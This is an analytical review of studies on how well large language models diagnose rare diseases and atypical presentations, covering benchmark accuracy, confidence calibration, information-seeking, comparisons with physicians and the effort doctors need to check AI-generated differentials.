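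The researchers counted every patient equally, which exaggerates the decline. Of the 1,167 less rare cases in the full collection, 405 are patients with neurofibromatosis type 1, a well-known genetic disorder that causes skin spots and tumours on nerves. When every disease counts equally instead, the small models' accuracy on less rare diseases is about 10% rather than about 40%, and their decline is two- to sixfold rather than nine- to 25-fold. Their accuracy on ultra-rare diseases is below 5% with both methods.

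The ranker's 25.6% is uncertain for a different reason. Curators had often written a disease's profile from the same publication as the patient's record. With this overlap, the ranker scored 49.4% on ultra-rare cases. It scored 25.6% after removal of the profile findings that only the patient's publication supports. Removing every finding that this publication supports, even if others do too, lowers the score to 5.2%, which is close to the scores of the best small models and far below DeepSeek's.

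The researchers consider the stricter control too harsh because it deletes knowledge about the disease. They also tested the ranker on 243 ultra-rare cases from three collections curated by other groups. It scored 23.0% overall, but 0%, 19.8% and 53.8% on the individual collections, so the average is a poor guide to what any one clinic should expect. The LLMs may have had an advantage of their own, if their training text included the published case reports.

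The ranker's accuracy is nearly flat across the prevalence bands partly because it scores only how well the findings match each profile, without using prevalence (a = 0 in the earlier formula). This helps on a collection in which ultra-rare cases outnumber less rare ones by four to one, but in a general clinic it would produce base-rate neglect.

### A ceiling on accuracy among endorsed cases

A tool with low overall accuracy could still be useful if its confidence reliably showed which of its answers were right. It could mark its first answer as reliable in the cases where its confidence is highest and leave the rest to a doctor. Jiang and colleagues show that low accuracy limits how well this can work.

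Suppose a system handles N cases, its first answer is right in a share p of them, and it endorses a share c. It has pN correct answers in total and endorses cN answers. The number of correct answers among those it endorses cannot exceed either figure. Dividing by cN gives the ceiling:

accuracy among endorsed cases ≤ min(1, p/c)

Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of the small models on ultra-rare diseases, is right in 4.6% of cases, or 46 of 1,000 patients. If it endorses 10% of its answers, or 100, at most 46 of them can be right, so even a perfect measure of confidence could not raise accuracy among endorsed answers above 46%. The only remedies are a better model, a longer list that counts as correct if the disease appears anywhere on it, or a less ambitious target. DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning is right in 22.4% of cases, which is more than the 10% endorsed, so its ceiling is 100%.

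A high ceiling does not guarantee high accuracy. Llama's ceiling would also be 100% if it endorsed only 2% to 3% of its answers, but only about 11% of those answers were right. Its stated confidence barely helped identify the correct ones. On ultra-rare diseases, a random correct answer from Llama had higher confidence than a random wrong one about 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 57% for the smallest Qwen model, 78% for the 14-billion-parameter one and 90% for the 32-billion-parameter one.

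The largest of these Qwen models could therefore distinguish its better answers from its worse ones, but it was still far too confident. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, rose from 0.42 on less rare diseases to 0.73 on ultra-rare ones. If that gap was all overconfidence, the model's stated confidence on ultra-rare diseases averaged more than 70%, even though its answers were almost always wrong. Another possible warning sign, the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, was misleading on ultra-rare diseases because wrong answers tended to get higher probabilities than correct ones.

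A doctor using one of these small models would get no warning that the model handles the patient's disease badly. The DeepSeek models' stated confidence was much more useful. In the 10% of ultra-rare cases where they were most confident, they were right roughly 69% to 79% of the time, counting ties in their favour.

For the phenotype ranker, the best signal was the gap between its first and second scores. The ranker was 81.0% accurate on the tenth of ultra-rare cases with the largest gap, but this falls to 12.3% under the stricter control for shared sources. The gap tends to grow with the number of recorded findings, so the signal is least available at a first visit. None of the 217 sampled patients with only one or two findings were in that tenth.

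### LLMs and phenotype rankers on the same cases

*Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 in Five Thousand Rare Disease Cases* (2024) was the earliest large test of an LLM on this type of record. It turned 5,267 coded records into prompts and noted where the correct diagnosis appeared in GPT-4's list. Its published successor (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2025) used 5,213 records from Phenopacket Store and found that LLMs had not reached the diagnostic accuracy of older tools. It compared seven LLMs with Exomiser, a phenotype ranker used by diagnostic laboratories and Britain's Genomic Medicine Service. OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, performed best among the LLMs.

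| Position of the correct diagnosis | GPT-4 | o1-preview | Exomiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 19.2% | 23.6% | 35.5% |
| In the first three | 28.6% | 31.2% | 46.3% |
| In the first ten | 32.5% | 36.8% | 58.5% |

The difference between the two tools grows as the list gets longer. Extending the list from one entry to ten raises Exomiser's accuracy by 23 percentage points and o1-preview's by only 13. In 63% of cases, the correct disease was not in o1-preview's first ten entries, so for most of its failures, a doctor could not have found the right answer by reading further down the list.

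Reese and colleagues scored the answers with software that matches disease names to a standard catalogue. Earlier studies relied on people to judge whether an answer was close enough, and in one such study of 80 published cases, two scorers agreed on only 66% of scores. The software also accepted the name of a disease family in place of an exact genetic subtype, because neither tool had the patient's genetic data.

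But the comparison may favour Exomiser. The researchers who ran the test list its developer, the Monarch Initiative, among their affiliations. The test records also come from the collection where Jiang and colleagues found the overlap between patient records and disease profiles. If that overlap inflated Exomiser's score as much as it inflated their own ranker's, it could explain the whole difference.

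The test also understates Exomiser's performance because it leaves out the patient's genome, which Exomiser normally uses. On 4,877 solved cases from Britain's 100,000 Genomes Project, Exomiser ranked the correct gene first 82.6% of the time. That result is more relevant than the 35.5% for a clinic that already has a patient's sequencing data.

### Rare diseases in hospital notes

Published cases are tidier than hospital records. *MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started with 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, a large collection of de-identified hospital records. Software searched their notes for rare diseases and found candidates in 223 patients. Four medical students reviewed these, and the researchers kept the 145 patients for whom at least three students agreed that the disease was real. The software also extracted an average of about 128 other findings per patient, compared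 with 16 in the records that Reese and colleagues used.

The researchers gave these findings to five open models and asked each for the ten most likely rare diseases. Llama 3.3 70B did best, ranking the recorded disease first in 20.3% of cases and listing it among the ten in 40.1%. Mixtral did worst, with 6.8% and 22.6%.

Bias toward common conditions such as heart attack and pneumonia cannot explain these omissions, because the prompt asked only for rare diseases. The models may still have been biased toward better-known rare diseases. The researchers attribute the omissions to poor ranking, because nearly all patients had at least one finding that appears in the profile of their disease. One shared finding is weak evidence, however, since by the researchers' count a single finding can appear in the profiles of as many as 1,026 rare diseases.

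The models did better when the patient's findings overlapped more with the disease's documented profile, so many failures may involve atypical presentations, which the next section covers. Some targets may also have been unfair, because a discharge summary can mention a rare disease the patient has had for years, while most of the 128 findings come from whatever caused the current admission. The study did not test physicians or a phenotype ranker on the same patients, so it is unclear how much more accurate the diagnoses could have been.

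### Cases on which LLMs outperform physicians

LLMs may be more accurate than doctors on rare diseases even when their accuracy is low. In Ao, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Comparative analysis of large language models on rare disease identification*, the best LLM identified 78.9% of 152 rare-disease cases, while physicians identified 26.3%. One possible reason is that an LLM has probably processed text about rare diseases that a doctor may never have seen.

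Microsoft's MAI-DxO has produced the best-known results of this kind. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and the benchmark, which turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate LLM with access to the full case answers the questions and reveals only the results of tests that have been ordered. If the published case does not include a test, this LLM invents a plausible result, so that a missing result does not hint at the diagnosis. Another LLM grades the final diagnosis, and a cost estimate discourages ordering every available test.

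MAI-DxO prompts a single LLM to play five members of a medical panel:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best separate them.
- Dr. Challenger looks for anchoring and for evidence against the leading diagnosis.
- Dr. Stewardship objects to expensive tests that add little.
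- Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

After a structured debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or gives a diagnosis. A list of only three diagnoses could easily omit a rare disease. Dr. Challenger partly guards against this by proposing tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 fixed on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong. With the panel, o3 considered poisons available in the hospital from the first round, asked about hand sanitizer, and confirmed the diagnosis with a targeted test. The estimated cost was $795 with the panel and $3,431 without it.

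In that 2025 version, o3 alone was right in 78.6% of cases, and the most accurate panel configuration reached 85.5%. The 21 generalist physicians in the study averaged 19.9%, but the researchers had barred them from looking anything up.

MAI-DxO's latest results appeared in *Science* in October 2026, alongside Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of the complex cases, while physicians diagnosed 22% unaided and 36% when they could look things up. On a new set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the emergency cases came from MIMIC-IV-ED, a collection of real emergency department records. It also attributes much of the improvement to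 stronger underlying models, the best of which were GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

These results are evidence against a strong common-condition bias in the best current systems. A system with that bias should do much better on typical cases than on complex ones, but MAI-DxO scored almost the same on both. The physicians did better on the typical cases, so MAI-DxO's lead over them was larger on the complex cases (47 percentage points) than on the typical ones (33).

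The journal chose the complex cases because they are difficult and instructive, so they do not specifically test rarity. Their diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to a newborn's low blood sugar caused by a hormone-producing tumour. The comparison left out specialists, who would normally take over many of these patients. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors.

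### One common disease and one rare disease

*Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and Guo, 2026) compares a common disease with a rare one more directly. The study used 28 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which affects 8.6% of people over 40 in China, and 28 cases of relapsing polychondritis, a rare immune disease that inflames cartilage in places such as the ears, nose and airways. Four Chinese models first listed three possible diagnoses from the initial information, then gave a final diagnosis after receiving the examination and test results.

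| Correct out of 28 | DeepSeek-V3 | Doubao 1.5 | Kimi K1.5 | Leftdoctor GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPD, first candidate | 25 | 23 | 25 | 25 |
| COPD, final diagnosis | 26 | 25 | 26 | 23 |
| Polychondritis, first candidate | 9 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Polychondritis, final diagnosis | 20 | 22 | 7 | 8 |

COPD should come first when the early symptoms fit both diseases, so the wide gap at the first stage is not evidence of bias. The final diagnoses are more informative, because by then the models had the findings that point to the rare disease. DeepSeek and Doubao used those findings to close most of the gap, while Kimi and Leftdoctor GPT still missed at least 20 of the 28 patients.

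The researchers also read the models' reasoning in all 55 wrong final diagnoses of polychondritis cases and sorted the errors by type. In nine of the 55, the model identified clues to the rare disease but still diagnosed a common one, an error that closely matches common-condition bias. Kimi and Leftdoctor GPT made four of these errors each, Doubao made one and DeepSeek made none. The most common error, with 21 instances, was ignoring negative evidence, such as a normal test result that counted against the model's diagnosis.

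The nine cases may be an undercount. The model overlooked a distinctive feature in another 14 cases, and a preference for familiar diseases could have contributed to those errors too. A model's written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to how it reached its answer. Because the study compares only one common disease with one rare one, it cannot separate the effect of rarity from other differences between them. COPD mainly affects the lungs and has well-defined diagnostic criteria, whereas polychondritis produces scattered signs in several organs and would be harder to recognise even if it were common.

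### Evidence of too many rare diagnoses

A model can also make the opposite error and choose a rarer disease when the patient has a common one. The clearest evidence is still the hospital study by Zhao and colleagues, in which older models often chose stomach cancer when the doctor had diagnosed gastritis. Most rare-disease benchmarks could not detect this error, because every patient in them has a rare disease.

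Suppose 10 of 10,000 patients have a rare disease. A tool names the right disease in 8 of them, but it also names some rare disease in 2% of the other 9,990, which is about 200 people. Only 8 of its about 208 rare diagnoses are correct, or about 4%. On a benchmark containing only those 10 patients, the same tool would score 80%.

Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of the patients in their journal cases was healthy or had a harmless condition, so they could not measure how often MAI-DxO diagnoses a disease that is not there. The emergency cases in the 2026 version are a better check. The system was right in 80% of them, so at most one answer in five could have been an unwarranted rare diagnosis. The COPD cases in the study by Wang and colleagues set a similar limit. The four models gave 12 wrong final diagnoses in 112 attempts, and the researchers traced ten to a missed feature and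 two to misinterpreted findings.

Accuracy scores are also weak evidence of whether a model judges pretest probability correctly. Dr. Hypothesis assigns a probability to each candidate, but the benchmark grades only the final diagnosis. A panel that started with a 30% probability for a disease when the correct figure was 1% could still reach the right answer after enough tests, some of them unnecessary. The overconfidence that Jiang and colleagues measured is related evidence, but it concerns the probability that an answer is right after the model has seen all the findings, so it doesn't show whether the model started from the wrong prevalence or gave the findings too much weight.

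### Why the results conflict

Measured accuracy depends heavily on which cases are used. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined 19 results from 15 studies. Top-1 accuracy averaged 21.7% on Phenopacket Store and 52.0% on RareBench, both collections of rare-disease cases. Diseases that affect fewer than one person per million make up 52.8% of the diseases in Phenopacket Store and 29.3% in RareBench. This is consistent with accuracy falling as diseases get rarer, but rarity cannot fully explain the difference. A third collection, MAC Medline, has almost the same share of these diseases as RareBench, yet LLMs scored 16% to 20% on it, compared with 32% to 46% for the best unaided LLMs on RareBench. The accuracy of a single system, DeepRare, ranged from 29% to 73% across collections.

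Case selection can also make a correct ranking look biased. Suppose disease A is 100 times as common as disease B, and certain findings are 50 times as probable in B. In the clinic, two out of three patients with those findings have A, so a good tool ranks A first. If a benchmark includes equal numbers of patients with each disease, 50 out of 51 patients with those findings have B, so the same tool is wrong about nearly all of them, while one that ignores prevalence is usually right. Part of the decline on Phenopacket Store could therefore come from models applying ordinary prevalence to a collection that does not reflect it.

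Models may also have seen the test cases during training. Nguyen and colleagues considered this a serious risk in 18 of the 19 results. They also describe MINT, a model with extra training on rare diseases. It was right in 47.6% of cases when the disease had appeared in that extra training and 7.0% when it had not. Prior exposure raises scores most for diseases with many published cases, which makes accuracy appear to fall more steeply as diseases get rarer.

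Nori and colleagues guarded against memorisation by setting aside their 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. Accuracy on these was about as high as on the rest, so memorisation probably does not explain the 2025 results. The newer models behind the 2026 scores may have trained on more of the cases.

The form of the input may also affect accuracy. In the analysis by Nguyen and colleagues, accuracy averaged 47.3% with ordinary clinical text and 39.6% with coded findings, but the difference was not statistically significant. Whether the model can gather more information probably matters more. MAI-DxO can ask about hand sanitizer or order the biopsy that would settle the diagnosis, while a model given a fixed list of findings cannot.

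Many of the low scores also come from old or small models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o account for 11 of the 19 results that Nguyen and colleagues combined. On the journal cases, GPT-4o scored 49.3% and o3 scored 78.6% with the same basic prompt. The small models' 4.6% on ultra-rare diseases still matters to a hospital that runs such a model to keep patient data on its own computers, but it is a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026.

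The evidence most lacks a comparison of LLMs with physicians at each level of rarity. The tests on Phenopacket Store and MIMIC-RD included no physicians, and the comparisons in which LLMs beat physicians give a single score for a whole set of cases. Physicians' accuracy might fall even more steeply than that of LLMs as diseases get rarer, in which case the models would be most useful for the rarest diseases, even though they are least accurate on them. Testing this would require giving physicians and current models the same patients, sorted by the prevalence of their conditions, with common and harmless conditions included.

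## Unusual presentations and incomplete information

A common disease can be as hard to recognise as a rare one when the patient does not match the textbook description or the doctor still knows little about the patient. In Bayes' theorem, an atypical presentation has a low P(x | d), meaning that the findings x are improbable even in patients who have the disease d.

In the chest pain case, a single missing feature greatly changes the estimate. The patient with tearing pain and a weak pulse in one arm had an 11% chance of dissection. Suppose a second patient has the same weak pulse but describes an ordinary ache. By the same illustrative figures, 60% of dissection patients and 98% of the others lack the tearing pain, a likelihood ratio of about 0.6. The second patient's chance of dissection is therefore only about 0.4%, and a heart attack is more than 13 times as likely. A tool is correct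 to rank heart attack first, so someone has to look for a further finding to identify the few such patients who do have a dissection.

### Common diseases that look unusual

*Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis for Common Diseases With Atypical Presentation* (March 2024) is an early test of this problem, now mainly of historical interest. Shikino, Shimizu and colleagues gave 25 cases from a Japanese journal for generalist doctors to ChatGPT, which was then based on GPT-4. Two physicians had sorted the cases into four categories by how much they differed from the typical presentation. ChatGPT received each patient's history, examination and laboratory results all at once and listed the possible diagnoses in order of likelihood.

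| Category | Cases | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis in first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (closest to typical) | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 (most atypical) | 6 | 0 | 1 |

ChatGPT's first five diagnoses included the right one in 9 of the 15 milder cases and 2 of the 10 more atypical ones, a barely significant difference (P = 0.048). These counts come from the study's case-by-case list. Its summary table has one fewer success among the milder cases (in category 1), which would make the difference non-significant.

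Two of the cases resemble the running example. ChatGPT ranked a heart attack second in a 55-year-old woman (category 2) and left an aortic dissection out of its first five in a 60-year-old man (category 4). It also left out appendicitis and shingles, which a tool that simply favoured common diseases should have listed. The low scores therefore suggest that ChatGPT struggled with atypical presentations more than it overweighted prevalence. But doctors had initially misdiagnosed these patients too, and the study included no typical cases or physicians for comparison, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT was unusually bad at diagnosing them.

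### Unusual cases with part of the text

In *CUPCase*, Perets, Ben Shoham and colleagues (2025) built a much larger test from 3,562 case reports published between 2012 and 2020. The reports include rare diseases, unusual presentations of common ones and unexpected responses to treatment, but the results do not separate these groups. An LLM removed the final diagnosis from each report. In the multiple-choice version, the model being tested chose between the true diagnosis and three similarly described entries from the US catalogue of diagnosis codes.

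GPT-4o chose the correct option in 87.9% of cases, and in 76.8% when it saw only the first 20% of each report. The multiple-choice format makes this much easier than diagnosing a patient at a first visit, where 76.8% would be remarkable for a doctor. Software picked the wrong options by similarity of wording, so some are implausible. For Gorlin syndrome, an inherited disorder that causes skin cancers, one alternative was "Goniosynechiae, right eye", an adhesion inside the eye. Even the weakest model in the study scored 77.5%. Like the curated records in rare-disease benchmarks, the opening of a case report probably also contains more information than a doctor would have at a real first visit.

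In a second version, which is closer to practice, the models had to name the diagnosis themselves. Perets and colleagues scored the answers by how similar they were in meaning to the true diagnosis, not by whether they were correct. GPT-4o's average similarity was 0.76 with the whole report and 0.68 with the first fifth, which they describe as retaining 88.6% of its performance. But the wrong options in the multiple-choice test had an average similarity of 0.68 to 0.70 to the correct diagnosis, so an answer that scores 0.68 may only be a related but wrong disease.

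### Differentials that failed more than 80% of the time

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) provides the most widely reported evidence that LLMs struggle early in a case. The study tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual. In each case, the models had to give a differential based on the patient's history, then received more information and answered questions about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment.

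*AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, the press release from the researchers' hospital system, Mass General Brigham, reports that every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time. The paper makes a weaker claim about differentials, that failure rates "often" exceeded 80%.

The questions ask for every answer that applies, and a response passed only if it included all the correct answers and no incorrect ones. If the answer key lists five conditions, a model fails if it names only four of them, or if it names all five plus an incorrect sixth. The failure rate therefore combines errors of omission and commission, and a list with one extra wrong entry counts the same as a list that leaves out a heart attack.

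Requiring every option to be judged correctly produces high failure rates even when most individual judgments are right. Suppose a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all ten right in 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, of attempts and fails the other 80%. A question about the final diagnosis is scored much less strictly because it normally has one right answer.

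The study's own summary score also implies that the models did better than the headline suggests. The score, called PrIME-LLM, plots a model's accuracy on five types of question as the corners of a pentagon and divides the pentagon's area by the area for a perfect model. If r₁ to r₅ are the five accuracies in order around the chart, this works out to

PrIME-LLM = (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₁) / 5

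A model with 20% accuracy on differentials and perfect accuracy on everything else would score (3 + 0.4)/5 = 0.68. Grok 4 scored 0.78, which requires at least 45% accuracy on differentials. Either the accuracy figures include partial credit or Grok 4 failed less often than the press release reports. Partial credit is more likely, because accuracy on differentials was only about 21 percentage points lower than accuracy on final diagnoses in the paper's regression.

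The grading adds some uncertainty. Nine medical students compared the models' free-text answers with the answer key, and only one student graded each response. Each model attempted every case three times, and a different student usually graded each attempt. This reduces the effect of any one student's habits but does not measure how often two students would agree on the same answer.

Rao and colleagues also tested the models without web search or optional reasoning settings, to compare the base models. Doctors often use products with both features, so the results may understate what those products can do. The results may also overstate the models' diagnostic ability, because the cases are public and may have been in the models' training data.

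The headline figure is a weak estimate of how often a doctor would receive a dangerous list. The study included no physicians, who might also fail often under the same rule. The comparison between stages is more reliable, since differentials were the weakest area for nearly every model. Rao and colleagues attribute this to premature closure, which means settling too early on a single answer. But the failure rate can't establish that, because a list that is too long also fails.

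### Real patients in an emergency department

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, reached a far more favourable result with a different kind of test. *Science* published the final version in April 2026. The main experiment used the records of real patients admitted from a Boston hospital's emergency department to a general ward or intensive care. OpenAI's o1 and two experienced internists read these records and each listed up to five diagnoses at three points: on arrival, after the emergency doctor's assessment and on admission.

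The arrival record contained little more than the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint and a nurse's note. Two other physicians established the final diagnosis from the whole record, including later visits. They then graded the lists without knowing which came from the model. The blinding worked well, as both graders answered "can't tell" more than 80% of the time when asked to guess the source. A list passed if it contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

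The published analysis covers 76 patients. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, o1's list passed in 67.1% of cases on arrival, and the physicians' lists passed in 50.0% and 55.3%. Medical Brief's *AI beats doctors in Harvard emergency triage diagnosis trial* reports that with the fuller record, o1 reached 82% and the physicians 70% to 79%, but this difference was not statistically significant. The model's lead was largest when the least information was available, the opposite of what one would expect from the headline from Rao and colleagues.

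The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they score answers differently. A list of five diagnoses with the right one in third place and four wrong entries passes in the Boston study and fails in the other. The Boston measure is closer to what an emergency doctor needs from a second opinion, which is a short list that includes the right disease. It also has a human baseline. With only the arrival record, experienced physicians missed the diagnosis in about half of the patients.

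One patient in the study had a blood clot in the lungs and was getting worse. The doctors stayed with a familiar explanation and thought the blood thinners were failing. The LLM correctly linked the decline to a less common cause, the patient's history of lupus, an immune disease that can inflame the lungs.

A model with high average accuracy could still do poorly on atypical patients. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points out that the study does not analyse which patients the model got wrong, so it is unclear whether its errors cluster in atypical presentations. All the patients were ill enough to be admitted, so the study leaves out the many who go home with reflux or muscle strain. The physicians also worked from text alone, without seeing the patients.

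The study separately examined dangerous, must-not-miss diagnoses in 18 teaching cases, using only the information available on arrival. An earlier version of the model, o1-preview, listed a median of 92% of these diagnoses, which was not significantly better than GPT-4 or the physicians. In the lowest quarter of its results, it listed 62% or less.

Other tests suggest that models can do well on ordinary cases and still reason inflexibly. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used questions meant to expose rigid thinking. Five physicians averaged 66% on them, while the best model scored 52% and o1 scored 48%. All the models tested are now old.

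Software for the public also seems to do better with typical cases. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The tool recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but its advice was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies overall. For impending respiratory failure, for example, it recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. By contrast, *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found, as its title indicates, that a tool for professionals tended towards caution. Both studies measured advice on urgency, so they are only indirect evidence about differentials.

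### Models that have to ask

In all of these tests, someone else chose what information the model would see. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) instead had the models choose it themselves in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*. Their benchmark, OncoRounds, has 20 invented cases of blood cancer, written by a specialist and reviewed by others. Most are difficult even for this field, with patients who have relapsed or already had a transplant.

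Each case has three rounds. A model first sees a brief description of the patient. It can then request one item at a time, such as a blood count or a biopsy, until it chooses to give a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan. The second round makes new items available. Genetic results and details of earlier treatment come only in the third.

| Average of 32 models | Round 1: outpatient visit | Round 2: hospital tests | Round 3: full classification |
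|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Share of available information obtained | 56.8% | 56.7% | 25.7% |
| Overall score | 58.0% | 55.1% | 51.2% |

By the third round, some models asked for only one or two items before answering, even though that round included the genetic results that treatment depends on. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% across all rounds. Every model did worse on the alternative diagnoses (43.6% on average) than on the diagnosis itself (66.6%). Software scored the answers, and Braitsch and colleagues warn that its scores for the alternatives are the least reliable.

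The benchmark also tracks whether a model recovers from a poor start. Of the 323 attempts in which the first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, 212 (65.6%) were still not fully right in the third round. The researchers interpret this as anchoring. The figure needs the other half of the results beside it:

| First-round diagnosis | Fully correct in round 3 | Wrong or partly correct in round 3 |
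|---|---|---|
| Fully correct (307 attempts) | 151 (49.2%) | 156 (50.8%) |
| Wrong or partly correct (323 attempts) | 111 (34.4%) | 212 (65.6%) |

If the first diagnosis were unrelated to the last, about 42% of the attempts in each row would end fully correct. The actual figure is 49% after a good first diagnosis and 34% after a bad one. That gap of 15 percentage points is a better measure of anchoring than the 65.6% figure, although some of the gap must come from the cases themselves, since a hard case tends to be hard in every round.

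A model can revise its diagnosis and still count among the 65.6%, because the correct answer becomes more specific with each round. In one case, the correct answer was initially myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder that can turn into leukaemia. By the third round, it was acute myeloid leukaemia with a particular subtype, genetic pattern and risk category. The models moved correctly from the first disease to the second but left out part of the classification, so they received only partial credit. Of the 29 attempts at this case that began fully correct, 26 ended with partial credit or less.

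Most of the apparent deterioration was of this kind. Between the first and third rounds, the share of completely wrong diagnoses fell from 17.0% to 11.6%, while the share of partly correct ones rose from 34.3% to 46.8%. Omitting the subtype is still a serious error in blood cancer, because the subtype can determine the treatment, but it is very different from sticking with a diagnosis of heart attack when the evidence points to a dissection.

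The strongest models corrected poor first diagnoses far more often than the others did. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its own, Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, and Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. These counts are small, but the correction rates vary too much between models for anchoring to be a fixed property of LLMs.

Braitsch and colleagues also had an LLM check 1,008 samples of the models' written reasoning for mistakes. It found mistakes in 8.8% of the samples, most often anchoring, premature closure and "search satisficing", which means ending the search after one plausible explanation. The researchers compare these errors to those of inexperienced doctors, though they tested no doctors. The models' diagnoses were wrong or incomplete much more often than that 8.8%, so the LLM usually found no mistake in the reasoning behind a wrong or incomplete diagnosis.

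### Missing knowledge and failure to ask

Comparing a model's errors on the same patients before and after more information arrives can separate a lack of knowledge from a lack of information. In the Boston study, o1 missed 33% of diagnoses on arrival and 18% on admission. In the multiple-choice version of CUPCase, GPT-4o was wrong in 23% of cases with the first fifth of the text and 12% with all of it. Later information removed nearly half of the early errors in both tests, so the models could evidently recognise those diseases once they had the findings.

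The errors that remained may reflect missing knowledge, poor weighing of the findings or a record that lacked the decisive clue. They include ChatGPT's errors in the 2024 study of atypical cases, where it missed most of the diagnoses despite having the full text, and small models' errors on the very rare diseases where they score close to zero.

Unlike the Boston study and CUPCase, OncoRounds required the models to obtain the later information themselves. In the last round, they requested only a quarter of it. A model that does not request the genetic results cannot name a genetic subtype, even with extensive knowledge of leukaemia. Models that obtained more of the available information also scored higher (correlation 0.69). Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the main limit is a failure to seek information, not a lack of medical knowledge.

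That conclusion is plausible but goes further than their experiment supports. A more capable model may both ask better questions and know more medicine, which would produce the same correlation. The experiment lacks a control run in which each model receives every item without having to ask. Any subtype a model still got wrong would point to a problem with knowledge or interpretation, and the errors that disappeared would be failures to ask.

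When strong current models fail to identify the broad disease, the evidence suggests that the larger problem is not asking for the necessary information, since they rarely name a completely wrong disease once they have the findings. For exact subtypes, it is unknown how much of the error comes from not asking and how much from misjudging the findings. AI systems can ask the necessary questions, as MAI-DxO did when it asked about hand sanitizer.

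Gathering information is also harder in a hospital than in a benchmark that supplies each item on request. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, Adam Rodman, a senior researcher on the Boston study, told Narang (2026) that LLMs are good at combining information a physician has selected and at questioning a patient, but not at the rest of the investigation, such as examining the patient or phoning other people. An LLM could suggest comparing the pulses in both arms of the patient with the ordinary ache, but a doctor would still have to feel them.

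## Why checking a list of diagnoses takes diagnostic expertise

A doctor who asks software for a differential still has to decide whether the list is right and complete for this patient. The verification burden is the time, knowledge and further testing this takes. The doctor would have done much of the same work to write the list unaided.

### The steps of a review

Suppose the doctor in the chest pain case asks an LLM for a differential. It returns heart attack, a clot in the lung, acid reflux and muscle strain, in that order, and leaves out dissection. A full review of this list has five steps.

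| Step | Question in this case | Knowledge needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the input | Did the prompt mention the weak pulse? | Which findings matter | Short, unless someone has to go back and examine the patient |
| Check each entry | Does reflux explain a weak pulse? | The features of every listed disease | Grows with the length of the list |
| Check the order | Does heart attack belong first? | Pretest probabilities and the strength of each finding | Short for an expert, long for anyone who must look up the figures |
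| Look for omissions | What else causes tearing pain? | Diseases that are not on the list | No clear end point |
| Choose tests | Does anything here justify a CT scan? | The danger of each disease and the accuracy and risks of each test | Minutes to order, hours or days for results |

Checking the input requires knowing which findings matter, and doctors disagree about that. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared DXplain with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on 36 difficult, unpublished cases. Three physicians read each case and marked the findings they thought relevant to the diagnosis. In a sample of the cases, half of the marked findings were marked by only one physician, and 20% by all three. Adding laboratory results to the prompt increased the number of cases in which GPT-4 Listed the correct diagnosis among its 25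 suggestions from 15 to 23.

A doctor can paste in the whole record instead of choosing which findings to include, but the model may then emphasise the wrong details. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* (Hunton, The and Ilgen, 2026) describes this trade-off and notes that most clinicians have had little guidance on judging their own prompts.

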